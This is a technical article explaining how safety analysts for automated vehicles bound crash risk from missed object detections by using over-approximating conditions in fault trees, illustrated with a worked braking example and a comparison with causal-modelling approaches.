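# Over-Approximation by Logical Implication in the Safety Analysis of Perception-to-Planning Pipelines

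## How missed detections become hazards in an automated vehicle

Over-approximation by logical implication is a technique for analysing the safety of automated vehicles whose perception relies on machine learning. Such a vehicle works as a pipeline in which sensors record the road, software finds and tracks the objects in the recordings, and a planner chooses how to drive. An analyst often cannot say exactly which perception errors lead to a crash. The technique replaces the exact answer with a simpler, broader condition that holds whenever the errors do lead to a crash, and the analyst then limits how often that condition may occur. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) develops this technique for automated driving. STEAM is its model of how errors develop over time, and MoSAFE is its method for tracing them back through a vehicle's design.

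Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle in its lane. The car's sensor delivers ten frames a second, and in some of them the object detector fails to report the stopped vehicle, which is called a missed detection, or false negative. The analyst has to determine which sequences of missed detections are dangerous. The car's approach takes up to 150 frames, and the detector may report or miss the vehicle in each one, so there are 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences (about 10⁴⁵), too many to test one by one.

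### What each component passes on

The sensor, a camera or a lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light), sends a frame to the detector, normally a deep neural network, which estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model, the maximum estimate is the greatest range at which the sensor and detector together can detect an object, and an estimate at this maximum means "nothing there". A missed detection is then an estimate at the maximum when a vehicle is within range.

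The tracker takes the most recent estimates and outputs a single best one. Real trackers use statistical estimators, but the model keeps only the "keep alive" rule, which is the part that matters for missed detections. The tracker drops an object after a fixed number of consecutive frames without a detection. Until then, it continues to output the object's distance as usual. An odometry component supplies the car's own speed, for instance from a wheel encoder.

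The planner uses distance and speed to compute an acceleration, which is negative for braking. This acceleration changes the vehicle's speed and position, which changes what the sensor records next. The pipeline is therefore a loop, and an error in one frame alters the situation in which all later frames are recorded.

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, point out that the decision-making part of an autonomous system has to treat the output of perception as true because it has no other source to check it against. Even a correct planner may therefore drive into an obstacle that perception missed. Other perception errors can also create hazards. Molloy and McDermid discuss false positives, where a car brakes hard for an object that does not exist and the car behind runs into it, and wrong classifications, which can lead to wrong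 predictions of where an object will move. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's worked example covers only missed detections.

### The braking example

The example has few parameters:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial speed, also the maximum speed | 15 m/s |
| Distance to the stopped vehicle | 117.5 m |
| Comfortable braking | 1 m/s² |
| Maximum braking | 8 m/s² |
| Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| Gap to leave at standstill | 5 m |
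| Time step | 0.1 s |

With no errors, the car brakes at 1 m/s² from the start. It needs 15 / 1 = 15 s to stop and covers 15² / (2 × 1) = 112.5 m, which leaves exactly the 5 m gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima chose the distance so that comfortable braking has to begin immediately. The approach can last at most 15 s, or 150 time steps, because any loss of braking brings the car to the stopped vehicle sooner.

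At every moment the planner computes the braking it would need to stop at the right place:

required braking = v² / (2(d − 5)),

where v is the speed and d the distance to the stopped vehicle. If the result is below 1 m/s², the car does not brake, and it accelerates if it is travelling below 15 m/s. Between 1 and 8 m/s² the planner applies the computed value, and above that it applies the full 8. It also brakes fully if the car is still moving inside the 5 m gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that such abrupt switching would make for a jerky ride, but a smooth planner would have to brake at about the same level on average, and they report simulation tests that support the simplification. They also assume perfect speed measurement, perfect distance whenever the tracker holds the vehicle, and no reaction delay.

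When a missed detection gets past the tracker, the ceiling value replaces d. The ceiling lies beyond 117.5 m, so the formula gives less than 1 m/s² and the planner stops braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call this an unintended braking interruption.

If a single-frame interruption falls on the first frame, before the tracker has a track to maintain, the car travels another 1.5 m at 15 m/s. The required braking then rises from 1 m/s² to 225 / (2 × 111), or about 1.014 m/s², a change no passenger would notice. If the interruption comes later in the approach, a tracker that tolerates a single miss keeps the error from reaching the planner.

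If the misses continue from the first frame, the car has covered 75 m without braking after 50 of them. That is most of the road, but the car can still stop safely by braking firmly at 3 m/s². After 65 misses it needs 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit. After five more, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The car has covered 105 m and has 12.5 m of road left, but full braking from 15 m/s takes about 14 m, so it hits the stopped vehicle at 5 m/s.

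The timing of a run of missed detections matters as well as its length. Czarnecki and Kuwajima simulate two braking interruptions of 1.9 s and 2.1 s, the first beginning about 2.6 s into the approach. Together they last 4 s, less than the 5 s that led to nothing worse than a firm stop above, but the car crashes at 6 m/s. An interruption at the start of the approach only uses up distance, because the car is already at its top speed. During a later interruption, the car also regains speed it had shed, and it has less road left in which to stop.

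The spacing of missed detections also matters. A detector that misses every other frame misses 75 out of 150, more than the 70 consecutive misses that ended in a crash. But a tracker that drops an object only after several consecutive misses would never drop this one, so the car would brake as if the detector had worked perfectly.

### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

The detector in this story has not broken down, but what it learned in training is sometimes not good enough. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which engineers usually call SOTIF, covers such cases. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may lie in the specification (a detection range too short for the roads the car will drive on) or in performance (a detector that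 misses too many vehicles).

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's behaviour causes. In the example, the hazardous behaviour is the lack of braking, and the hazard is the potential for a collision with the stopped vehicle. The missed detection is an error inside the system that may or may not lead to them.

A *scenario* is the driving situation in which the behaviour occurs, including the road, the weather and other road users. In this example, the car is approaching a stationary vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions within a scenario by what they affect. The presence of the stationary vehicle affects both the camera image and the harm that failing to brake can cause. The vehicle's colour affects only the image, while road friction affects only the harm, because it changes how well the car can stop.

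A *triggering condition* is a scenario condition, or a combination of them, that activates an insufficiency. For a missed detection, it includes the missed vehicle and whatever made it hard to detect, such as fog or an unusual appearance. Triggering conditions are a good reason to worry about long runs of misses, because fog that hides a vehicle in one frame will usually still be there a tenth of a second later. Misses may well cluster more than they would if they were independent.

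An *acceptance criterion* states what level of risk counts as reasonable. It can be qualitative, but the useful kind for this purpose is a number, for example an upper limit on the crash rate for each class of injury severity, which an engineer might express as the average distance driven between crashes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima split such a limit with the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

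P(behaviour and scenario) = P(behaviour | scenario) × P(scenario).

The more often the car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane, the lower the probability of lost braking the criterion can allow on each approach.

ISO 21448 also classifies scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that the aim is to reduce the risk in hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. The braking example is a known scenario, and even a careful analysis of it cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of.

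Two related standards have different scopes. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical or electronic systems, and it presupposes that the intended function is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the vehicle's AI elements.

ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 were all under revision in October 2026. The first edition of ISO 21448, from June 2022, is still the published one, but ISO has marked it for revision and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 also still stands. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* has a twelve-week ballot with a start date of 14 October 2026, and ISO lists the same ballot for Part 10. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 and has been marked for revision since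 February 2026. Work on a full series of standards under the number 8800 has only just begun. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the terms, entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026.

### Fault trees

An acceptance criterion applies to the whole vehicle, while a missed detection occurs in its perception subsystem. Analysts traditionally connect the two with a fault tree. They put the system-level failure (the *top event*) at the top, the events that could cause it beneath, and then the causes of those, stopping at events that need no further breakdown. The probabilities of these final events, called *leaves*, come from tests or field data.

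Gates join the levels. An AND gate means the upper event occurs only if all the events below it occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and the top event is "the car does not brake for the stopped vehicle". In this example, with invented numbers, the camera channel fails to report the vehicle on a given approach with probability 0.01 and the radar channel with probability 0.02. The planner receives no report of the vehicle only if both fail, so this is an AND gate, and if the failures are independent the probability is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The brakes fail with probability 0.0001. Either problem alone produces the top event, so an OR gate joins them, and the probability at the top is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)(1 − 0.0001), or about 0.0003.

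The result at the AND gate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the same heavy rain causes both sensors to fail, they could fail together with a probability of up to 0.01, fifty times the product. At the OR gate, by contrast, adding the probabilities of the events below it never gives too low a figure, whether or not the events are independent. An estimate that can err only by overstating the danger is called *conservative*.

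Classical fault trees suit missed detections poorly because each leaf event either occurs or does not. The event "the detector misses the vehicle" covers both a harmless miss in a single frame and a run of 70 missed frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use patterns over time as events, such as "at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames". Besides the usual causal arrows, their trees have a second kind of arrow, which means only that one event never occurs without the other.

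### Why accept false alarms

Ideally the analyst would write down the *exact cause set*, the set of all and only the sequences of missed detections that produce the hazardous behaviour. This set is awkward to describe even for the braking example, which is about as simple as a driving scenario can be, because whether a sequence belongs to it depends on length, timing, spacing and the tracker's rule.

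An *over-approximation* is a larger set that is certain to contain the entire exact set and is easier to describe. For instance, the analyst might count missed frames and flag every sequence that reaches some threshold, wherever in the approach the misses occur. If the threshold is low enough, this flags every sequence that causes a crash. It also flags some harmless ones, very likely including the one in which the detector misses every other frame. A harmless sequence that is flagged is called a *spurious hazard*.

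Since the larger set contains every dangerous sequence, its probability is at least as high as that of the dangerous sequences alone. If tests show that the larger set is rare enough to meet the acceptance criterion, then so is the exact cause set, even though nobody has written it down. The criterion requires an upper bound on the probability of danger, but crashes collected from simulation can give only a lower bound, because the collection almost certainly leaves some out.

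Over-approximation requires the detector's developers to keep harmless sequences rare as well as dangerous ones, so a detector that would never have caused an unacceptable number of crashes may fail the test. This adds expense and may reduce performance elsewhere, but it leaves the safety claim intact, whereas overlooking a single class of dangerous sequences could make the claim false. The protection still depends on the model's accuracy. If the real tracker drops vehicles sooner than the modelled one, or the real brakes respond late, a sequence outside the flagged set may still end in a crash.

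## Cause and implication in a fault tree

Analysts usually draw a fault tree to find the causes of a failure. An over-approximation instead gives a condition that must have held if the failure happened. Both appear as boxes joined by arrows, so it is easy to mistake such a condition for a cause. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's trees distinguish the two by using one kind of arrow for causation and another for implication.

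### Two relations

To claim that A causes B is to claim that changing A would change B. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, built a formal theory of causation on this idea, and *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) applies it to traffic. A *structural causal model* is a network of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a function that computes its value from the variables whose arrows lead into it and from background influences outside the model. To intervene on A, the analyst replaces A's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(A = a). If the probabilities of B differ between values of a, A has a causal effect on B. Fixing B then has no effect on A, because the arrows from B cannot lead back to A. A cause also comes before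 its effect in time.

*Material implication*, the "if ... then" of elementary logic, requires far less than causation does. "A implies B" is false only when A occurs and B does not. It requires no mechanism or order in time, and it leaves open what would happen if somebody changed A. It also entails its *contrapositive*, "if B does not occur, neither does A."

If it rained on Tuesday, it rained that week. The implication always holds, but Tuesday's rain is part of the week's rain, not a cause of it. Rain at some point in the week is also at least as probable as rain on Tuesday, so a forecaster who expects the whole week to stay dry can predict a dry Tuesday without studying Tuesday separately.

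A later event can imply an earlier one. Thunder implies that there has been lightning, but muffling the thunder would not prevent the lightning. Causation also often holds without implication. Fog causes missed detections, but a detector will still report many vehicles in fog.

### The four nodes of the diagram

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's causal diagram for the braking example has three nodes in a row and a fourth underneath. Each node is a pattern, meaning a set of sequences, and it occurs when the car's approach produces any sequence in that set. With the example's numbers filled in, the diagram amounts to this:

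exact cause set at the detector → tracker error pattern → braking interruption pattern

exact cause set at the detector ⇒ at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames

The node on the right is the top event of the fault tree. It contains every approach in which the car fails to brake as intended for at least 19 of the 150 time steps. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate this threshold from the car's motion. In their model, the car cannot crash if there are fewer than 19 such steps.

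The matching pattern at the tracker's output is in the middle. The tracker reports no vehicle for at least 19 steps although one is there. Each of these steps makes the planner interrupt its braking for that step, so the two patterns have the same form and numbers.

The left-hand node is the exact set of causes at the detector, which here are the sequences of missed detections that make the tracker produce the middle pattern. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call this set the *weakest precondition pattern*. They can define it but have no simple description of its members.

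Causal arrows, drawn as single lines, join these three nodes from left to right. Each is marked ⇔, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima admit is a slight abuse of notation. It means that the pattern on the right occurs, after some delay, if and only if the pattern on the left does. This is stronger than most causal claims because, within the model, the cause always produces its effect and is its only source. All three patterns therefore have the same probability.

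A double line, the implication arrow, leads from the exact cause set down to the fourth node, the wider pattern. The wider pattern contains every sequence with at least 19 missed detections, wherever in the approach they fall. The implication holds because the tracker can remove missed detections but never adds any, so 19 errors at its output require at least 19 at its input. Because the tracker can remove them, the wider pattern also has no upper limit below 150. Even if the analyst cared only about interruptions of 19 to 35 steps, a sequence with 60 missed detections could belong to the exact cause set, because the tracker might remove 30 of them.

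The converse is false, because the sequence in which the detector misses every other frame fits the wider pattern even though the tracker masks every miss.

The inequality between the probabilities follows at once, because the wider pattern consists of the exact cause set and whatever else it happens to contain:

P(at least 19 missed) = P(exact cause set) + P(at least 19 missed, but outside the exact cause set).

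The last term cannot be negative, so the wider pattern is at least as probable as the exact cause set and therefore at least as probable as the hazardous braking interruption. The argument holds even if missed detections are not independent, which is useful because fog can hide a vehicle for seconds at a time. However, the exact cause must imply the wider pattern. The reverse implication would give a lower bound, which is useless here.

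Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that the top row is both a structural causal model and a small fault tree, while the fourth node, "at least 19 missed", belongs to neither. That node does not specify which frames are missed, so intervening on it has no single effect. If an engineer forces the detector to miss 30 frames, the misses do nothing when spread out over the approach but can cause a collision when they come in a row at the worst moment.

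The diagram also does not extend to a crash. Many approaches with 19 or more interrupted steps end safely, including the one in which the car rolls on for 50 frames and then brakes firmly. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add another implication in their template for a *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. They require that a crash in the given scenario implies the hazardous behaviour pattern. They then take the probability of a crash given that pattern to be 1, because a closer figure is hard to establish. The bound on crashes therefore depends on implications at two places, with the causal arrows between them.

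### Why engineers settle for the wider pattern

The planner was easy for Czarnecki and Kuwajima to analyze because its exact cause set has the same simple form as the interruptions it produces. The tracker was harder, although their model of it contains only one rule. They expect more realistic decision logic to be harder still, and they want tools that let an engineer trade the complexity of a description against its precision. They also expect fault trees with several implication arrows, because an analyst may have to work backwards from a pattern that is already too wide and then widen the result again.

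A test engineer can also measure a count of missed detections, which gives it a practical advantage over an exact description. A company that supplies a detector can record test approaches to a stopped vehicle and find the share with 19 or more misses, without needing the carmaker's planner or tracker. Czarnecki and Kuwajima see this as a way to write limits on error patterns into interface specifications, so that suppliers can develop and test their components separately. Separate testing may also allow deeper tests for the same budget.

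Tracing causes back from the detector's output is difficult because the detector is a neural network. To show that fog made the detector miss a vehicle, an engineer would want the same image without the fog and with nothing else changed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that anyone can always produce such counterfactual images. The detector may miss a vehicle because of the vehicle's surroundings, image noise, or some general look of the scene that nobody can put into words. They think research on explaining neural networks' decisions still lacks methods that would help.

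The implication arrow concerns which misses are dangerous, so it does not itself solve the problem of the missing images, which is about why misses occur. But it gives the analyst a pattern simple enough to count, so the analyst can stop the causal analysis at the detector's output and measure how often the pattern occurs there.

### Earlier fault trees built on logic

Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that they know of no earlier use of implications to represent over-approximation in fault trees. But computer scientists had been connecting fault trees with logic for decades.

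The term "weakest precondition" comes from Edsger Dijkstra, who used it in the 1970s to reason about programs. Suppose a program subtracts a car's braking distance from its distance to an obstacle, and the hazard is a negative result. The weakest precondition for the hazard is that the obstacle is closer than the braking distance, which covers exactly the states that lead to the hazard. At speeds up to 15 m/s, full braking takes about 14 m at most. At those speeds, the condition "the obstacle is closer than 15 m" is an over-approximation, because it covers every hazardous state along with many safe ones.

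In *Software fault trees and weakest preconditions*, Clarke and McDermid (1993) used a form of this reasoning to capture the meaning that software fault trees already implied. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues had earlier used such trees to produce "failure templates" for single Ada statements. In the method, as NASA's software engineering handbook describes it, the analyst puts the hazard where a proof of correctness would put the desired result. If the weakest precondition is false, the hazard can never occur, and if it is true, the program is inherently unsafe.

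An over-approximation must hold whenever the hazard occurs, but it can also hold when the hazard does not occur. For example, the hazard cannot occur if the obstacle is more than 15 m away, but a car travelling at 5 m/s, 14 m from the obstacle, can still stop in less than 2 m. A weakest precondition is exact by definition, so Clarke and McDermid provide the backward reasoning but not the deliberate widening. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also point out that Clarke and McDermid's nodes are single faults, such as a defective line of code, rather than patterns over time.

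For systems that change over time, Schellhorn, Thums and Reif (2002) built on earlier research and sought to remedy its shortcomings. Their *Formal fault tree semantics* defined the meaning of fault trees in interval temporal logic, which expresses statements about stretches of time. This made it possible to prove that a tree is correct and complete. In a complete tree, the failure can occur only if one of the listed combinations of causes has occurred. Completeness is therefore an implication from the failure to its causes, which is what an upper bound needs. If an analyst replaced one of the causes with a wider condition, the tree would remain complete, although the wider condition would no longer be enough to produce the failure. The logic of over-approximation was thus largely available by 2002, even though Schellhorn and his colleagues wanted to prove correctness as well as completeness.

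Torrini, Caspi and Raymond (2007), in *From Fault-Trees to Safety Conditions*, also gave their trees a temporal meaning and wrote an algorithm that extracts safety conditions from a tree. A model checker, which searches through the possible behaviours of a model, then tests whether the control software meets those conditions. An engineer uses the tree to obtain a requirement on a component, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima do for the detector.

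In *A Formal Transformation Method for Automated Fault Tree Generation from a UML Activity Model*, Dickerson, Roslan and Ji (2018) argue that the lines in a conventional fault tree have no well-defined meaning, since a line may join a part to a whole at one gate and a cause to its effect at another. They build their own trees from chains whose arrows mean only material implication.

Dickerson and colleagues start from a type of flowchart in the modelling language UML. If step 2 of a process can begin only after step 1, then the completion of step 2 implies the completion of step 1. This implication runs backwards in time, like the one from thunder to lightning. By contraposition, if step 1 fails to complete, so does step 2, which follows the order of events. Dickerson and colleagues link such implications into what they call a fault propagation chain, convert the chain into a fault tree,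 and try the method on a traffic management system. They conclude from a truth table that the later fault is at least as probable as the earlier one, which is the inequality Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on.

To calculate the probability of failure in a chain, they separate each step's own failures from those that reach it from earlier steps. If two consecutive steps fail on their own with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02, independently of each other, the process fails with probability 0.01 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.0298, the same as for an ordinary OR gate.

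These arrows are similar but serve a different purpose. The failure of step 1 stops step 2, so a reader who takes the arrow as causal is not misled. In the braking example, however, the exact cause set is a subset of "at least 19 missed detections" and does not cause it. Dickerson and colleagues also use implication, but to describe how faults spread rather than to replace a cause that is too complicated to write down.

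Other work computes exact causes automatically. Kölbl and Leue (2018), in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, use a tool called QuantUM, which explores every state of a model and finds the shortest ordered sequences of events that cause a hazard. It uses counterfactual reasoning, in effect checking whether the hazard would still occur without those events, and draws the result as a fault tree with probabilities. Sometimes the cause is that an event did not occur. Kölbl and Leue compare two ways of assigning an automated vehicle's software functions to its hardware, and they explicitly exclude the non-linear behaviour of the neural networks in perception. Their method suits discrete faults, such as a broken processor, for which an analyst has less need to over-approximate.

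The claim to novelty seems to hold in a narrow form. None of this work uses an implication arrow next to causal ones to mark where an analyst has replaced an exact cause with a wider condition. The backward reasoning, the temporal logic, the implication arrows and the inequality are all older, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima's statement that they know of no earlier use is provisional in any case. They mainly add a notation, which is useful because an analyst who widens a cause in an ordinary fault tree without marking it leaves the next reader to believe that every node is a cause.

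### Whether assurance needs causes

ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify triggering conditions, such as fog that hides a vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that this "may neither be feasible nor necessary to assure safety". They propose dividing the conditions a car will meet into partitions by vehicle type, vehicle pose, road layout and weather, and testing the detector in each. The analyst multiplies the rate of the error pattern in each partition by how often the car encounters that partition, then adds the results to get the total. If the detector does badly in the fog partition, the total is the same whether the fog itself, the wet road or the glare of headlights causes the errors.

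They keep the causal arrows from the detector's output to the brakes, and doubt only the need for causal links between conditions outside the car and the detector's errors. They concede that such links would help in repairing a weakness and would strengthen the safety case, and that lists of known triggering conditions can guide the choice of partitions.

Koopmann and colleagues take the opposite view, that developing and safeguarding automated vehicles requires a causal understanding. Their main example is a slippery road, which they define as one with a coefficient of friction of 0.4 or less. They measure danger as the share of the available steering or braking that a situation demands, whichever share is greater. They derive a rule from a causal model of what makes a road slippery and what follows, for instance that the car shall not operate at or below 0 °C with 10 mm or more of precipitation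 an hour. They compare this with the rule "always keep 5 m away from other traffic". The distance rule would also lower the average measure of danger, but it would not help a car that swerves on an empty icy road, and it would make the car keep a pointless distance from parked vehicles. They argue that it also could not support a claim in a safety case that the car copes with slippery roads as a class of danger.

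The example does not quite answer Czarnecki and Kuwajima's objection, though. Friction does not affect the camera image, so it belongs to the part of the problem where they too use a causal model.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the point of disagreement, because its examples concern perception itself. (The two papers share four authors, so they are not really independent.) In a *Bayesian network*, arrows connect variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The arrows may run in any order that reproduces the overall probabilities. In a *causal* Bayesian network they run from cause to effect, so the analyst can calculate the effects of an intervention as well as the probabilities given an observation. Gansch and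 colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data, since experts' numerical estimates are prone to bias.

In their first example, the weather affects both how brightly objects appear and how well a camera-based detector finds them, and brightness has an effect of its own on detection. It is sunny 60% of the time, rainy 30% and snowy 10%. Their tables give the following shares of missed objects:

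| Situation | Missed objects |
|---|---|
| Overall | 5.5% |
| Brightness happens to be high | 4.8% |
| An engineer sets brightness high in all weathers | 5.9% |
| An engineer sets brightness to medium in all weathers | 5.1% |

High brightness goes with fewer misses only because 82.5% of high-brightness moments are sunny, and the detector does well in the sun. If an engineer forces high brightness in all weathers, the weather proportions go back to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the miss rate becomes 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 0.0585, or 5.85%, which is worse than doing nothing. Gansch and colleagues then model an imperfect processing step that adjusts the brightness of the camera image before detection. Brightening the images on the basis of the correlation raises the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, while aiming for medium brightness on the basis of the causal calculation lowers it to 5.39%.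 The differences are small and the numbers illustrative, and Gansch and colleagues acknowledge that the approach still needs testing on real data. But the correlation gives the wrong sign for the effect of brightening, and more data of the same sort would not correct it.

The example is weaker as an argument against partitioning. The miss rates in sun, rain and snow are 3.8%, 7.3% and 10.35%, and their average, weighted by how often each condition occurs, is 5.5%. An analyst who only wants to know how often this detector misses objects in this climate gets the right answer from that average, without any arrows.

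If the analyst chooses the wrong partitions, the estimated miss rate can be dangerously low. Suppose the analyst sorts the test data by brightness alone and finds miss rates of 8.2%, 5.3% and 4.8% for low, medium and high brightness. The manufacturer then wants to sell the car in a region with 30% sun, 30% rain and 40% snow. Weighting the old rates by that region's brightness levels gives an estimate of 6.1%. If the detector behaves in each kind of weather as it did before, the true rate is 7.5%, which sorting by weather would have given. The brightness partitions fail because low brightness coincides with snow far more often in the new region than in the test data.

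Czarnecki and Kuwajima seem to be right that an analyst can establish an error rate without knowing why the errors occur, at least where the tests match the conditions of use. Applying that rate to other conditions requires either some knowledge of what causes the errors or new tests. Their suggestion that known triggering conditions should guide the partitions already uses some of this causal knowledge. The practical dispute is over how much of it an analyst needs and whether to model it formally. A manufacturer that wants to claim conformity with ISO 21448 must still address the requirement to identify triggering conditions, even if the statistical argument is sound.

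### Repairs, design changes and accidents

Nobody in this dispute claims that an implication can replace a cause when deciding what to fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector produces at least 19 missed detections in 100 of every million approaches. In 99 of them it flickers, losing the vehicle for a frame at a time, and in one it has the long gap that makes the car crash. If the supplier fixes the flicker, the rate of approaches with at least 19 missed detections drops from 100 to 1 per million, but just as many cars crash as before. That rate was a valid upper bound on the crash rate throughout, but the supplier could not use it to tell which errors to fix.

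A causal model can provide that guidance. In their second example, which also uses made-up data, Gansch and colleagues combine two sensors. Heavy traffic hampers the second sensor directly and hampers the first because other vehicles block its view. They calculate that 82% of heavy traffic's effect on the combined system comes through the second sensor alone and 2% through the blocked view alone, while the rest arises only when both act together. The second sensor is clearly the one to improve. The system misses objects 2.49 times less often than average when nothing blocks the view, but part of this advantage comes from the lighter traffic and larger objects that tend to go with a clear view. They estimate that preventing blocked views would, by itself, reduce misses by a factor of only 1.97.

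Engineers who use ordinary fault trees seldom meet this discrepancy. Gansch and colleagues explain that a tree with independent leaves has no common causes, so what an engineer would observe when a leaf event is absent matches what would happen if someone prevented it. The usual rankings of leaves by importance therefore have a causal meaning if the leaves really are independent. This does not extend to a node at the end of an implication arrow, because preventing the wider pattern may not prevent the hazard.

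Design changes raise a similar difficulty. If engineers let the tracker keep a vehicle's track through nine missed frames instead of one, fewer sequences of missed detections affect the planner, so the exact cause set shrinks and the car becomes safer. The condition "at least 19 missed detections" stays the same, because it allows for a run of misses that begins before the tracker has found the vehicle. Its probability also stays the same, since the detector has not changed. Someone who looked only at the implication arrow would conclude that the new tracker had achieved nothing. To see the benefit, the analyst has to use the causal arrows to work out again which sequences affect braking. The analyst also has to do this after changes that make the car less safe, such as a planner that brakes later, because 19 may no longer be a safe threshold.

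*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems* (Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2019) presents a framework for debugging and for settling liability. It uses the record of a failed run and the specification of each component to test whether a suspected group of components that broke their specifications caused the failure. The group corresponds to a necessary cause if the failure would have been avoided had those components behaved correctly, and to a sufficient cause if their faults would have produced the failure even if everything else had worked.

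Suppose the detector in the braking example misses the stopped vehicle in the first 65 frames, and the brakes then respond half a second late. After 65 frames the car is 20 m from the vehicle, and it covers another 7.5 m before the brakes take hold. That leaves 12.5 m, less than the roughly 14 m it needs to stop, and it hits the vehicle at 5 m/s. The car would have stopped in time if the brakes had responded promptly. The half-second delay would have been harmless if the detector had worked, since braking at about 1.07 m/s² from then on would still have stopped the car at the right place. Each fault was therefore necessary for the crash and neither was sufficient, a finding that an investigator, an insurer or a court could use. The over-approximation shows only that the detector missed at least 19 frames, which is equally true of every approach in which the detector flickered and the car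 stopped without trouble.

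## Deriving the bound from vehicle to detector

Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive the threshold of 19 missed detections by working backwards from the vehicle's motion to the detector. They first calculate how long the moving car can go without braking before a collision becomes possible. They then work out what the planner must have received if it did not brake for that long, and what the detector must have reported for the tracker to pass that on.

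### Switching off the brakes in the model

The vehicle model does not include perception, so the planner always receives the true speed and distance. The car is a point on a line. To study a failure, Czarnecki and Kuwajima put a switch between the planner and the car. They divide the approach into steps of 0.1 s, numbered from zero, and a set ρ lists the steps in which the switch cuts off the planner. In those steps, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² if it is travelling below 15 m/s and otherwise holds its speed. In all other steps, it does what the planner computes. For example, the set {26, …, 44} removes braking for 1.9 s, beginning 2.6 s into the approach. The model records whether the car reaches the stopped vehicle and, if so, at what speed.

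The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the car accelerates during an interruption. By the same equations, an accelerating car could hit the stopped vehicle after 1.97 s without braking, compared with 2.96 s for a car that held its speed. The assumption is conservative because this planner accelerates on an empty road, and a real car that accelerates more gently than the modelled one is safer.

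*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar one-dimensional motion model to score each missed detection by the hardest braking it later requires. That calculation can underestimate the risk when vehicles accelerate or brake, so the paper adds a separate test based on the positions each vehicle could reach. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid part of this problem by assuming the worst acceleration during the interruption.

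Leaving perception out of the vehicle model also means that the 1.97 s figure still holds if a carmaker replaces the detector or the tracker, and only the later steps need repeating.

### Why one interruption is worse than several

There are still 2¹⁵⁰ possible sets ρ. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state, without proof, a theorem that several separate interruptions can always be replaced by a single one that has the same total duration and causes a higher impact speed. The analyst then has to examine only single interruptions, which differ only in when they start and how long they last.

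Most of the reason for this lies in how the required braking, v² / (2(d − 5)), changes over time. While the car applies exactly the required braking, the value stays constant. During an interruption it climbs. If a is the required braking at some moment and the car is speeding up at 1 m/s², differentiating the formula gives the rate of climb as

2a(a + 1) / v.

On a normal approach, a is 1 m/s². An interruption therefore raises the required braking faster at lower speeds, by about 0.33 m/s² per second at 12 m/s and by 1 m/s² per second at 4 m/s.

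Next, we take two interruptions with some braking between them. We postpone the earlier one until it runs straight into the later one, starting it at a speed that brings the car to the join as fast as before. The braking that used to separate the interruptions now comes before both, so the car is slower throughout the postponed interruption than it was originally, and the required braking climbs further. At the join, the car's speed is the same as before, but the stopped vehicle is closer. The rest of the combined interruption adds the same speed and covers the same distance as before, so the car comes out of it just as fast, with less road left.

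This proof sketch does not cover a car that is already braking at its limit between the interruptions, or one that has almost stopped when the later interruption begins.

Joining two interruptions into one of the same total length can make the crash much more severe. In the simulation described earlier, interruptions of 1.9 s and 2.1 s made the car crash at 6 m/s, and the later one began when the car was moving at about 10 m/s. If they are joined into one 4 s interruption that begins at about 8.2 m/s, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 12 m/s before the interruption ends. Czarnecki and Kuwajima reproduce the original 6 m/s with a single interruption of only 2.39 s.

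### The shortest dangerous interruption

Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that the shortest interruption for a given impact speed has a closed-form solution, but they do not give it. Deriving it for their example takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let u be the car's speed when the interruption begins. The car has been braking at 1 m/s² until then, so it is u²/2 + 5 metres from the stopped vehicle. After τ seconds without braking it is travelling at u + τ and has covered uτ + τ²/2 metres. It then brakes at 8 m/s². If it comes to rest just as it touches the stopped vehicle, then

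(u + τ)² = 2 × 8 × (u²/2 + 5 − uτ − τ²/2),

and solving for τ gives

τ = (4/3)√(u² + 5) − u.

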